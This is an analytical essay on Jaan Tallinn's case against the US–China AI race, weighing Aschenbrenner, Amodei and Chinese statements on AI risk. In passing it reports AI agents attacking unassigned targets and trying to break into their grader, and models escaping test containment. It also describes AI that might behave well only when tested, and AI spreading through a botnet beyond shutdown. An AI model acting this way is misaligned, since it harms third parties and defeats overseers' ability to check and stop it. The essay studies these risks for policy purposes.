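# Jaan Tallinn on the US–China AI race and international cooperation

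## The claim that the West must outrun China, and where Tallinn stands

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who was one of the founding engineers of Skype, the internet telephone service. Since about 2009 he has worked on the risk that humans lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies building it. He disputes the race claim, a common argument that the United States and its allies must develop advanced AI as fast as possible because China will otherwise get there first.

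Speakers mean different things by "there", but often they mean superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The competitors are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training them takes enormous amounts of compute, the chips and electricity that AI runs on. Building a superintelligence is a separate problem from alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

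Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the idea, traces American worry about losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then, the claim that the West must outrun China has come to include at least three arguments, which people tend to treat as one although they need different evidence.

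### Three arguments in one claim

The first argument for outrunning China is that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to command everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this at length in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He draws on the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to the coalition's lead of twenty or thirty years in sensors, guided munitions and similar technology.

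He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists working day and night, so that decades of military research might take a few years. A country one to three years ahead in AI would have the kind of advantage the coalition had. It might even find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of months might suffice. He also fears that a dictator with obedient robot police would no longer have to worry about coups or uprisings.

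This argument depends mostly on two assumptions, that AI will compress research by that much and that it will obey the country that built it. Tallinn mainly disputes the assumption that it will obey.

Others make the case more simply. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The ad linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had also told a House subcommittee, according to Transformer, that the country fastest to work new technology into its war-fighting wins.

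None of that requires superintelligence, which makes it easier to believe but also less alarming. Aschenbrenner concedes in *Situational Awareness* that the United States could fall behind in one or two ordinary military technologies and keep the balance of power through strength elsewhere, so the urgency comes from the assumption that AI will not be an ordinary technology.

Those who say the West must outrun China argue that even if AI is this dangerous, the United States cannot slow down because China will not. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasons that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent, and so would be tempted to cheat. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building some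 more gained little. An agreement to hold back superintelligence would be more like total disarmament, where a small secret programme could overturn the balance of power.

He also had to show that China could compete, since a rival that can't catch up is no reason to hurry. In 2024 he wrote that China was making chips good enough for AI and had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. He expected it to steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. He was predicting that China would try to compete. He wrote of "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to the technology, and advised planning as though it would.

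By 2026 the argument was common in political speech. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A month later, Babin, a member of Congress, wrote in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the country must do "whatever it takes" to win.

The remaining argument is more appealing to people who worry about safety. A Western lead would allow time for caution. Aschenbrenner writes that in a close race neither side could risk stopping to check its work, whereas a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by pausing for six months at the critical moment or by moving compute from capability to alignment research. Once America had clearly won, it could offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits,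 in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

This is in tension with "as fast as possible". A lead makes nobody safer until the leader slows down, so the argument is for going fast now in order to slow down later, and it depends on the leader recognising when to do so. The leader can also slow down only as much as its lead allows.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has openly accepted that cap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had told them to attack. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at agreement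 with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Yet the same essay treats a Chinese lead as a "grave danger". Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, an argument that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. In his view, if projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party took the lead, they would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they escaped those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones.

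Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but thinks the danger has been asserted more than shown. He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last, and argues that a better model does not mine minerals or build drone factories. That objection seems right, and Amodei's sentence about drones does not address it. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of fearing uncontrollable AI everywhere except in China, where he treats it as an obedient weapon. This is less fair, because the quoted passage allows for both a Chinese AI that goes wrong and one that works.

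A harder problem for Amodei is the size of the lead. In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic wrote that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese labs are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. If American companies may slow only by the amount of their lead, and the lead in models is short, they can't get most of the year or two unless the lead grows or China slows as well.

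Anthropic has pressed hard for the first. Chhabra (2025), its witness before the Senate that December, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. A Chinese slowdown would fall under the last step of Amodei's plan, which is to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei has critics on both sides. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) used the argument about Chinese competition against him within days. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accused him of stirring up a cold war and noted that he had told CBS News he holds "a hawkish position on China". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that when he returned to Congress with proposals in December, they were poorly received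 outside his own company.

### How companies carried the claim to Washington

Technology companies learned early on that invoking competition with China was useful in Washington. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over his company's handling of personal data, that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its submission to the Trump administration on the administration's AI plan, in support of requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. Transformer documents these cases, along with the large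 Pentagon contracts that Scale AI and the software company Palantir won while their chiefs were urging the military to spend more on AI.

People have used the same premise to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports so that America stays ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. If fear of China can justify both policies, it is a less decisive argument than the people who invoke it think.

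Nvidia or OpenAI could profit from the claim and still be right, but their commercial interest is a good reason to examine the argument before trusting them. The same applies to Tallinn, who has a good deal of money in the race himself.

### Tallinn's position and his money

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia. In late April 2026 he said on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that the Soviet Union had been a dystopia ruled by lofty abstract ideas and that he has been a little sceptical of all such ideas since. If his view of China is wrong, naivety about communist rule is unlikely to be the reason.

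Tallinn ran a games company, then helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and later Skype. Around 2008 he came across essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. After a meeting the following year, he decided to make those dangers his next subject. He co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge and then the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other dangers. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), an official biography for a conference in Singapore, also lists him as a former investor director of DeepMind, now part of Google.

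Tallinn rejects only part of the race claim. In the Manifold interview he raised the objection himself, expecting listeners to think "But China", and began his answer with "Yes", saying that international coordination is necessary. He also said that a company that slows down alone removes itself from the race. He therefore shares Aschenbrenner's premise that it achieves little for one company or country to slow down while its rivals continue. Aschenbrenner concludes from this that America must win, whereas Tallinn concludes that the parties need an agreement and thinks it wrong to assume in advance that China would refuse one. He also doubts that the winner would control the AI it had built.

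The objection to Tallinn is that he led Anthropic's first funding round, so he helped one of the competitors get started and stands to gain from the race he deplores. His own history of the field strengthens the objection. He said in 2026 that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had for a while hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety, but that the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and others appeared.

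It is unclear how much Tallinn stands to gain. Hsu asked him about a figure of about $10 billion for his Anthropic stake, but warned that it came from an AI system and could be totally wrong. Tallinn did not confirm it. He said he had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because a conflict of interest would interfere with his work at places like the Future of Life Institute.

He gave his general defence five years earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), with DeepMind as his main example. He said critics assume the companies would have gone unfunded without his investment, and "that's just not true", because someone else would have invested. He can only change whose money they take, and he wants to displace what he calls "profit maximizing money".

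Tallinn's complaint about venture capitalists concerns their legal duties, and he counts many of them as friends. They manage other people's savings and must seek the highest return for them, so an investor who gave up profit for the public good could be sued. Someone investing his own money can give up that profit. Tallinn's investments also gave him access to the companies. He has joked that he bought shares so he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, and says he has literally done so.

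The defence assumes that the round would have filled without him, which nobody can check, and that a friendlier shareholder makes some difference later. His own later remarks cast doubt on the second assumption. When Hsu asked him in 2026 whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to hold back its Mythos model, he answered "not directly" and explained that each stakeholder has less of a voice as the company grows. He added that he does not think he can make a company do something it does not want to do.

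None of this is much reason to doubt what Tallinn says about China, though, because he disagrees with Anthropic's public position that democracies must stay ahead. An agreement that slowed every company would probably cost a shareholder money, unless it protected established companies from newcomers. Some people have suspected that the regulation Amodei calls for would do that too. But Tallinn's praise for Anthropic's restraint over Mythos deserves more skepticism.

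### What he has said, and where

Tallinn has expressed his views mostly in interviews. The four long ones relevant here are Palladium's *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'* (2019), the Future of Life Institute's podcast of April 2021, and two conversations with Hsu (Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* in 2024 and another in April 2026). Hsu introduced him in 2026 as a three-time guest, so there is at least one more interview. Tallinn has also signed several joint statements. The Future of Life Institute initiated two of them, a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in frontier development and a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Signing a joint statement shows agreement with its wording, but it is weaker evidence of a signatory's views than the signatory's own words.

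China is rarely the main subject of these interviews. In 2021 it came up because the host asked. Manifold's published topic list for the 2024 conversation gives about three of the forty-three minutes to how ideas about AI differ around the world. The settings were also friendly. The 2021 host was speaking for an institute that Tallinn had co-founded, and in 2026 Hsu was making a documentary about extinction risk. Neither pressed him hard on China. The published transcript of the 2026 interview also attributes some of his answers to an interviewer and some questions to him, so readers have to infer from the content who is speaking.

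Tallinn's website lists his priorities for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. General searches for his views turn up interviews but no full essay by him on China, though one may exist. Readers therefore have to piece together his case against the race claim from his answers in four interviews, two of which took place before ChatGPT was released.

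## Why Tallinn thinks neither side would control superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's case for winning the race assumes that a superintelligence will obey the country that builds it. Tallinn doubts that it would obey anyone. His reasons are scattered through his answers to Manifold in April 2026, and in order they run roughly like this:

1. Companies grow AI systems, they don't design them. They train a model first and then test it to find out what it can do.
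2. People keep today's AI in check mainly through the abilities it still lacks, and it keeps gaining abilities.
3. Competition rewards companies for replacing people with AI, including the people who build AI.
4. Once AI can maintain its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help, nobody can simply unplug it.
5. It would therefore matter little whether an American or a Chinese company had built it.

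Tallinn stated the first four himself. The last is an inference, because he never says outright in the interview that the builder's nationality is irrelevant. He comes closest when he says that "everyone" is in deep trouble because of the race, and when he describes superintelligence as something "we likely would lose control of", where "we" means people in general. Bauschard made the point directly in September 2026, when he asked why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make factories, alliances and minerals irrelevant.

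### How control could slip away

Tallinn uses "grown" to mean that engineers write the training procedure but not the abilities it produces. He compared testing a system after training to examining an alien that has just stepped out of a machine. Speaking to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, he drew a parallel with evolution, an unthinking process that still produced something stronger than itself.

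That is a good reason to expect surprises but a weaker one to expect disobedience, since farmers bred docile cattle for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. To show that ignorance is dangerous, Tallinn needs another premise. He supplied it in 2021, when he said that an unaligned AI is plausibly easier to build than an aligned one. A civilisation only just clever enough to build AI would then probably build the unaligned kind. He called this "the usual argument" and did not try to prove it. He wanted a wider margin of error first, as when engineers make a structure stronger than it needs to be.

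Some later evidence supports Tallinn's view. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had told them to attack. Individual agents also sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to break into the system that was grading it. Amodei writes that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Tallinn's claim that people control AI through its weaknesses leaves out the other way to control it, which is to train it to want what people want. If that worked, an AI could have every human ability and still be safe. Tallinn knows this, so his claim makes sense as a judgement that such training does not work well enough yet. He pointed out in April that existing models had already escaped from test environments meant to contain them.

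Tallinn's account of competition has held up best. He gave two examples of AI helping to build AI: coding agents that write the software for training their successors, and chip designers who use AI to design the chips it will run on. He then asked listeners to imagine an AI company that automates one job after another, ending with the chief executive's, and continues developing AI with no employees left. No single decision in that story looks like handing over control, but people become the slow part of the process. In 2021 Tallinn thought humans run a million to a billion times slower than an AI would.

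*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI's contribution to AI research was already the main reason AI progress had accelerated drastically since the summer.

Tallinn answers people who say they would just pull the plug by pointing to COVID. Governments tried, in a sense, to pull the plug on the virus, and it is still going. He also mentioned grass, which grows without needing an economy. He says he keeps repeating the request "No self-sustaining AI, please."

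Self-sustaining AI and superintelligence are separate ideas. A virus sustains itself without intelligence, and a brilliant AI that depended on human-run chip factories and power stations could still be switched off. Tallinn expects the economy to remove that dependence. In one of his scenarios, robots replace the people who build data centres and then the people who guard them, and data centres outbid farms for land. He called it easy to understand but probably not very likely, because it has too many steps.

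The comparison with COVID understates the difficulty for an AI, which would have to take over or rebuild some of the world's most complicated supply chains, while a virus finds everything it needs inside its host. But an AI might become very hard to remove long before it did that. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The swarm would still rely on people to keep the electricity on, but they could hardly shut it down without shutting down many other things too.

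Another obstacle requires no new abilities in AI. When Tallinn discussed the off switch in 2021, he described a coordination problem in which people join races because others have joined them, and then can't get out. A company may be able to turn its AI off but decline to because its rivals' systems would keep running.

Tallinn expects that neither side would control a superintelligence, but he leaves a good deal of room for being wrong. He began the April interview by saying that nobody knows how the future will unfold. He refuses to give a probability of catastrophe, for fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he offered a hypothetical one: if he gave up his work on AI and spent his time dancing, humanity would be "probably like 80, 80% doomed or something". He also sees some hope in the possibility that an AI only just able to sustain itself, or to do massive damage, acts too early, before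 a superintelligence arrives that nobody can do anything about.

### Four players, and a race "mostly in the US"

Tallinn said in April that if he were designing a tabletop exercise about AI, it would have four players: the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and the rest of the world. Chinese companies would not be a separate player. Hsu had just said that Beijing could restrain them fairly easily if it wanted to, and Tallinn agreed.

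In Tallinn's account, the companies "don't really have much free will". They have to keep releasing the best models they can as fast as possible, because their revenue and investment depend on it. The US government is the most powerful player but is deeply conflicted, since almost all of its economic and competitive advantage comes from the companies it would have to restrain. The Chinese government is "a bit of a joker", because he cannot tell what lies behind its reasonable-sounding words. The rest of the world has most of the people and economic resources but is not paying attention. He thinks the situation would change quickly if other countries were as alert to AI as Denmark was to American threats to annex Greenland.

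The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Tallinn thinks the race among the companies matters more. He said international treaties would be easier to create if people abroad realised how much trouble they were in from a race "that is happening mostly in the US". On this view, OpenAI hurries more because of Anthropic and Google than because of Beijing, and American law could relieve much of the pressure without other countries' consent. The race claim obscures this competition by treating American companies as one team.

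His description of Washington as unwilling to steer is now slightly out of date. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). A three-week intervention does not amount to a policy of slowing down, but it shows that the government can overrule the companies.

The phrase "mostly in the US" is also out of date. In July, three months after the interview, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that American leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The heads of Chinese labs now talk openly about AI that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs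 reports that one of these labs, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

### How much time a lead could buy

Tallinn disputes the idea that a lead in AI provides safety, citing the failure of Hassabis's plan to build a lead at DeepMind and then use it to work on safety. He explains that talent and ideas move between companies, so none of them gets very far ahead of the others. A company that stopped to use its lead would have little time before the others caught up.

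This is the only real trial of the strategy that he cites, and it was between companies. A national lead could last longer than a company's, because moving to Beijing is a much bigger decision for an engineer than changing labs within San Francisco, and the United States restricts the export of advanced chips to China. To use that lead, though, Washington would have to slow all the American companies at once. If only the leader slowed, the American company in second place would overtake it.

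Most estimates of the current US lead over China compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a Chinese company makes the best open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka adds that American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the real gap is longer.

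Estimates of the lag are larger for cyberattack skills. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Even Kimi K3, which did so well at coding, was significantly below the frontier when the institute and its American counterpart tested it for *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

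So the lead is about three months on general tests and perhaps six on one of the abilities that governments worry about most. When Aschenbrenner explained how a country could use its lead to improve safety, he imagined one that was two years ahead. He also wrote, in the chapter *the free world must prevail*, that every month would matter. That could be true even of a short lead, since far more research may get done in a month once AI is doing most of it. But faster research would also bring dangerous abilities sooner, and nobody knows whether safety work would speed up as much.

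Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower development, not a few months. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks it will probably require an international agreement. His group wrote *AI 2027*, and Tallinn said he mostly defers to that forecast on timing, so Lifland's argument is a fuller version of Tallinn's position and not independent support for it.

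### Slowing down alone

Anthropic agrees with Tallinn that a company achieves little by slowing down alone. The company said that a pause by one lab would change which lab is ahead without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Critics of Amodei's September essay quoted this passage back at him.

*Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, says that companies and countries are both under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Tallinn treats this reasoning the same way for Anthropic and the United States, and it is hard to see how he could accept it for the first and reject it for the second.

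A government that accepted Tallinn's argument that superintelligence would escape its builder's control would have no reason to want to be first, because that would only bring the disaster forward. But leaders who think they have a fair chance of keeping control still have an incentive to race, so the argument can restrain governments only as far as they believe it. This may be why, when an interviewer asked what prevents people from simply talking to China, Tallinn said the main missing piece was "respect for what AI could be".

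Tallinn called Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model the first serious counterexample to his belief that companies will not regulate themselves. He said that once one company goes against the incentive to release everything immediately, it might relieve the pressure on everyone else.

That hope has had mixed support since then. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by that evening, according to Parekh. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Public agreement is easy to give, however, and others were catching up with what Anthropic had withheld. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap in offensive cyber skills.

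Tallinn worries about AI building AI, and holding back a release doesn't prevent that by itself either. A company can keep a model from its customers and still use it to develop the next one.

At the end of November Anthropic took two steps that do concern development. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on better ones. Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

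The waiting period would have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if it applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but even the 60-day wait he wants in law would gain about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

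These figures come from one model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only the direct delay. Tallinn hoped that one company's restraint would make restraint easier for others, and nobody has measured that effect. But if rivals only copy what Anthropic has done so far, the time gained will be only weeks.

### If alignment turns out to be solvable

If researchers learn to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend, it will matter enormously whom it obeys. Aschenbrenner's fears about conquest and unshakeable dictatorship would then fully apply, and Tallinn could no longer answer them by doubting that anyone would be in control. His inferred conclusion about nationality therefore depends on the premise he borrowed in 2021, that unaligned AI is easier to build than aligned AI, and on the race ending before anyone learns to build aligned AI.

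Amodei is fairly hopeful about alignment, given time. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause, including the letter Tallinn's institute initiated, made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Tallinn gives a different reason for the letter, which is that society needed time to react to ChatGPT. He says the six-month deadline was meant to show that no pause was feasible without governments.

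AI companies also plan to use AI to speed up safety research. If that works, the acceleration Tallinn fears might also produce a solution sooner. Lifland calls these plans nebulous, and even taking them into account, he does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

It would also be hard to check whether the research had worked, since a superintelligence might recognise that it was being tested and behave well for that reason.

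Evan Hubinger, one of Amodei's researchers at Anthropic, sounds less hopeful than Amodei does. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Hubinger as writing on September 9 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also doubted that the work was clearly on course to produce one, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

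Such statements from company leaders call for some caution because, as Tallinn said, admitting the danger makes a leader more credible to talented staff and so helps with recruitment. That motive hardly applies to Coxon, who was leaving, and Hubinger's admission is awkward for a company whose reputation rests on safety.

The lack of a plan today doesn't make the problem unsolvable, but a government racing to superintelligence now would be betting on a solution that its own experts say they don't have. In April, Tallinn guessed that the world was spending less than a billion dollars a year on making AI safe and about a trillion on building it up, though he admitted that the line between the two is hard to draw.

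A weaker conclusion therefore seems better supported. If alignment is difficult but possible, rushing makes it less likely that anyone keeps control, whichever country is ahead. Who leads would still matter, because one leader might be more careful than another, or use an obedient AI less cruelly. Lifland, who wants AI research paused as soon as possible, accepts that the leader could matter. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race regardless, he would have America resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

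## What Tallinn has seen of China, and whether it would accept limits

Lifland's advice applies if China is determined to race whatever America does. Tallinn thinks people assume this too quickly. He has been visiting China since the early 2000s, but he has said little about it in public and keeps warning that he doesn't know it well.

### Visits, friendships and a study of fiction

Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that he had braced himself to revisit his Soviet childhood on his first trip to China. He found the country much softer and more liberal than the Soviet Union he remembered. But that trip took place more than a decade before Xi Jinping's rule hardened, so it doesn't show how Beijing would treat AI now.

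Tallinn told Palladium in July 2019 that Chinese AI researchers worked under a harsh "cowboy capitalism" and were so busy making money that philosophy and ethics played no part in their daily thinking. Yet he found them much more open than Western researchers to talking about long-term dangers. He said someone who had worked on AI at MIT for forty years would have a dismissive "cached response" ready, whereas the Chinese researchers were newer to the field and would think the argument through with him.

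This is his most direct evidence, because it comes from his own conversations. But people who are willing to discuss an argument may not act on it, and the observation may be out of date, since Chinese AI is no longer a young field with few positions to defend. He was also a little inconsistent: he suggested that China might be the one exception to the rule that almost nobody thinks long-term, then said that its government, like its people, had very strong incentives to compete in the short term. Someone had given him a document listing Chinese AI projects, but he had not read it yet.

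In 2021 the Future of Life Institute's host asked how companies in countries as adversarial as America and China could cooperate. Tallinn said that people were increasingly "slaves to game theory" when it came to AI, and that he was trying to make friends everywhere and get them talking to each other, especially engineers at AI companies. He noted that he was not from an English-speaking culture and that he was sitting in Estonia, between Beijing and New York. Ties between institutions seemed to him far harder to build, but he hoped that trust between individuals might spread upwards.

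He gave no example of a Chinese engineer he had brought into these conversations, or of a decision they had changed. When Hsu asked about his strategy in 2026, he talked about legislators and public demand for rules and did not mention such friendships.

Tallinn offered even less first-hand observation in the 2024 conversation on Manifold. When Hsu asked whether he talked about AI risk while in Japan, Tallinn described a Cambridge study comparing stories about AI in different cultures. As he remembered it, Terminator-like disasters dominate Western stories, while in the typical Chinese or Japanese story, robots become conscious and are then just like us, so the problem is how to live with them. He called this a positive story that "just doesn't make sense". Hsu brought up Astro Boy, the lovable robot child of Japanese cartoons, and Tallinn asked who would stop such robots from developing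 their own successors.

### His answer to "But China"

By April 2026 Tallinn agreed that limits on AI need international coordination, and he argued that nobody should conclude that coordination with China is definitely impossible, because the Chinese, "in their words at least", had been saying they were open to it. He did not say that China would sign an agreement or keep one. He found the Chinese government's statements "very reasonable and adult", but still considered the government the joker among his four players.

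Tallinn put some of the blame on the people who could talk to China. He found that they lacked respect for AI and were still dismissing it as "some piece of nerd math".

Hsu made the more hopeful argument. He had just returned from Beijing and Shenzhen, where he had met leading AI researchers. He said they were less convinced than Americans that human-level AI was close, but assumed that the government can and should regulate companies. Hsu argued that if China's leaders "really feel deep down" that AI threatens everyone's existence, restraining the companies would be easier and more natural there than in America. Tallinn replied, "Exactly."

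Tallinn said he had little visibility into China but had heard that its thinking was behind. Hsu had just told him so, so his remark adds little independent evidence. His knowledge of China seems to have become less direct, from his own conversations in 2019 to a study in 2024 and hearsay in 2026. It is enough to show that some Chinese researchers will listen, but not what the Politburo would do.

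Hsu's point is also only about what Beijing could do, and a government that can order its companies to stop can also order them to speed up. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"; 杨, 2026), an article in a Communist Party theory magazine, counts the state's power to concentrate resources on key technologies among China's advantages in AI.

So a lot depends on what China's leaders would do once they were convinced. Aschenbrenner expects any government that understood superintelligence to race for it. Tallinn once had a similar worry. In 2019 he said that an arms race between states would make proper coordination impossible. He was comforted that casual observers underestimated AI, and hoped they would continue to. Now he wants governments to take it much more seriously.

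The change is understandable, since ChatGPT made AI impossible to ignore, but the old worry remains. Chinese leaders who took AI seriously might still race if they feared an obedient American superintelligence more than losing control of their own. Hsu and Tallinn are counting on them to fear losing control more.

### Whether Chinese thinkers confuse consciousness with competence

In April, Tallinn said that people in Asia, including China, tend to confuse consciousness with competence. He said they expect AI to grow more competent until it becomes conscious, after which society must work out how to welcome it as a new member. He called this "just deluded thinking". The distinction matters because an AI would not need to be conscious to seize a power grid, so anyone waiting for signs of consciousness could miss the danger.

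Some Chinese writing fits the description. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, by logogram, describes a scientist who hoped around 2015 that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than people and would help them transcend their physical limits. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop its own consciousness. But this makes him more cautious, because he thinks people could not understand or control such a mind very well and it might be malevolent.

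Others separate the two ideas as clearly as Tallinn does. 肖 (2026), in *如何给智能体划边界？* ("How should we draw boundaries for AI agents?"), reports a lecture that Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave on November 20. Fang said there is no evidence that AI is conscious and that it can be dangerous anyway. If an agent that plans for itself gives its goal more weight than its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it. He proposed four rules:

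- An AI may make its own plans but not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself but not approve its own upgrades.
- It may use resources but not set up a self-driven loop of expansion.
- It may use tools but not widen its own permissions.

The second and third rules come close to Tallinn's plea for no self-sustaining AI.

Yang makes a version of the mistake with a different consequence. He argues that AI is a new tool of production because it has no consciousness or moral responsibility of its own, and he treats panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding to clear up. An official who agreed with him would see little to fear, rather than prepare to welcome robots into society. That seems a more serious obstacle to an agreement than Astro Boy.

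### What Chinese officials have said about the danger

Tallinn did not say which statements he meant when he called Beijing's words reasonable. In the same month, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded and that campaigns for an international treaty, published a list of such statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It begins with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would end in a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Premier Li Qiang called in July 2025 for a global framework as soon as possible.

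MIRI collected only favourable statements, so its list doesn't show how typical they are. The most explicit warnings on it come from scientists. Zeng told the Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed the 2023 pause letter from Tallinn's institute. Andrew Yao, who like Zeng helps lead the AI safety institute China founded in 2025, has warned of "existential risks" from models clever enough to deceive people. The officials on the list mostly ask for rules and discussion. The list includes only one specific limit accepted by a Chinese leader. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

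The official language has since become stronger. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

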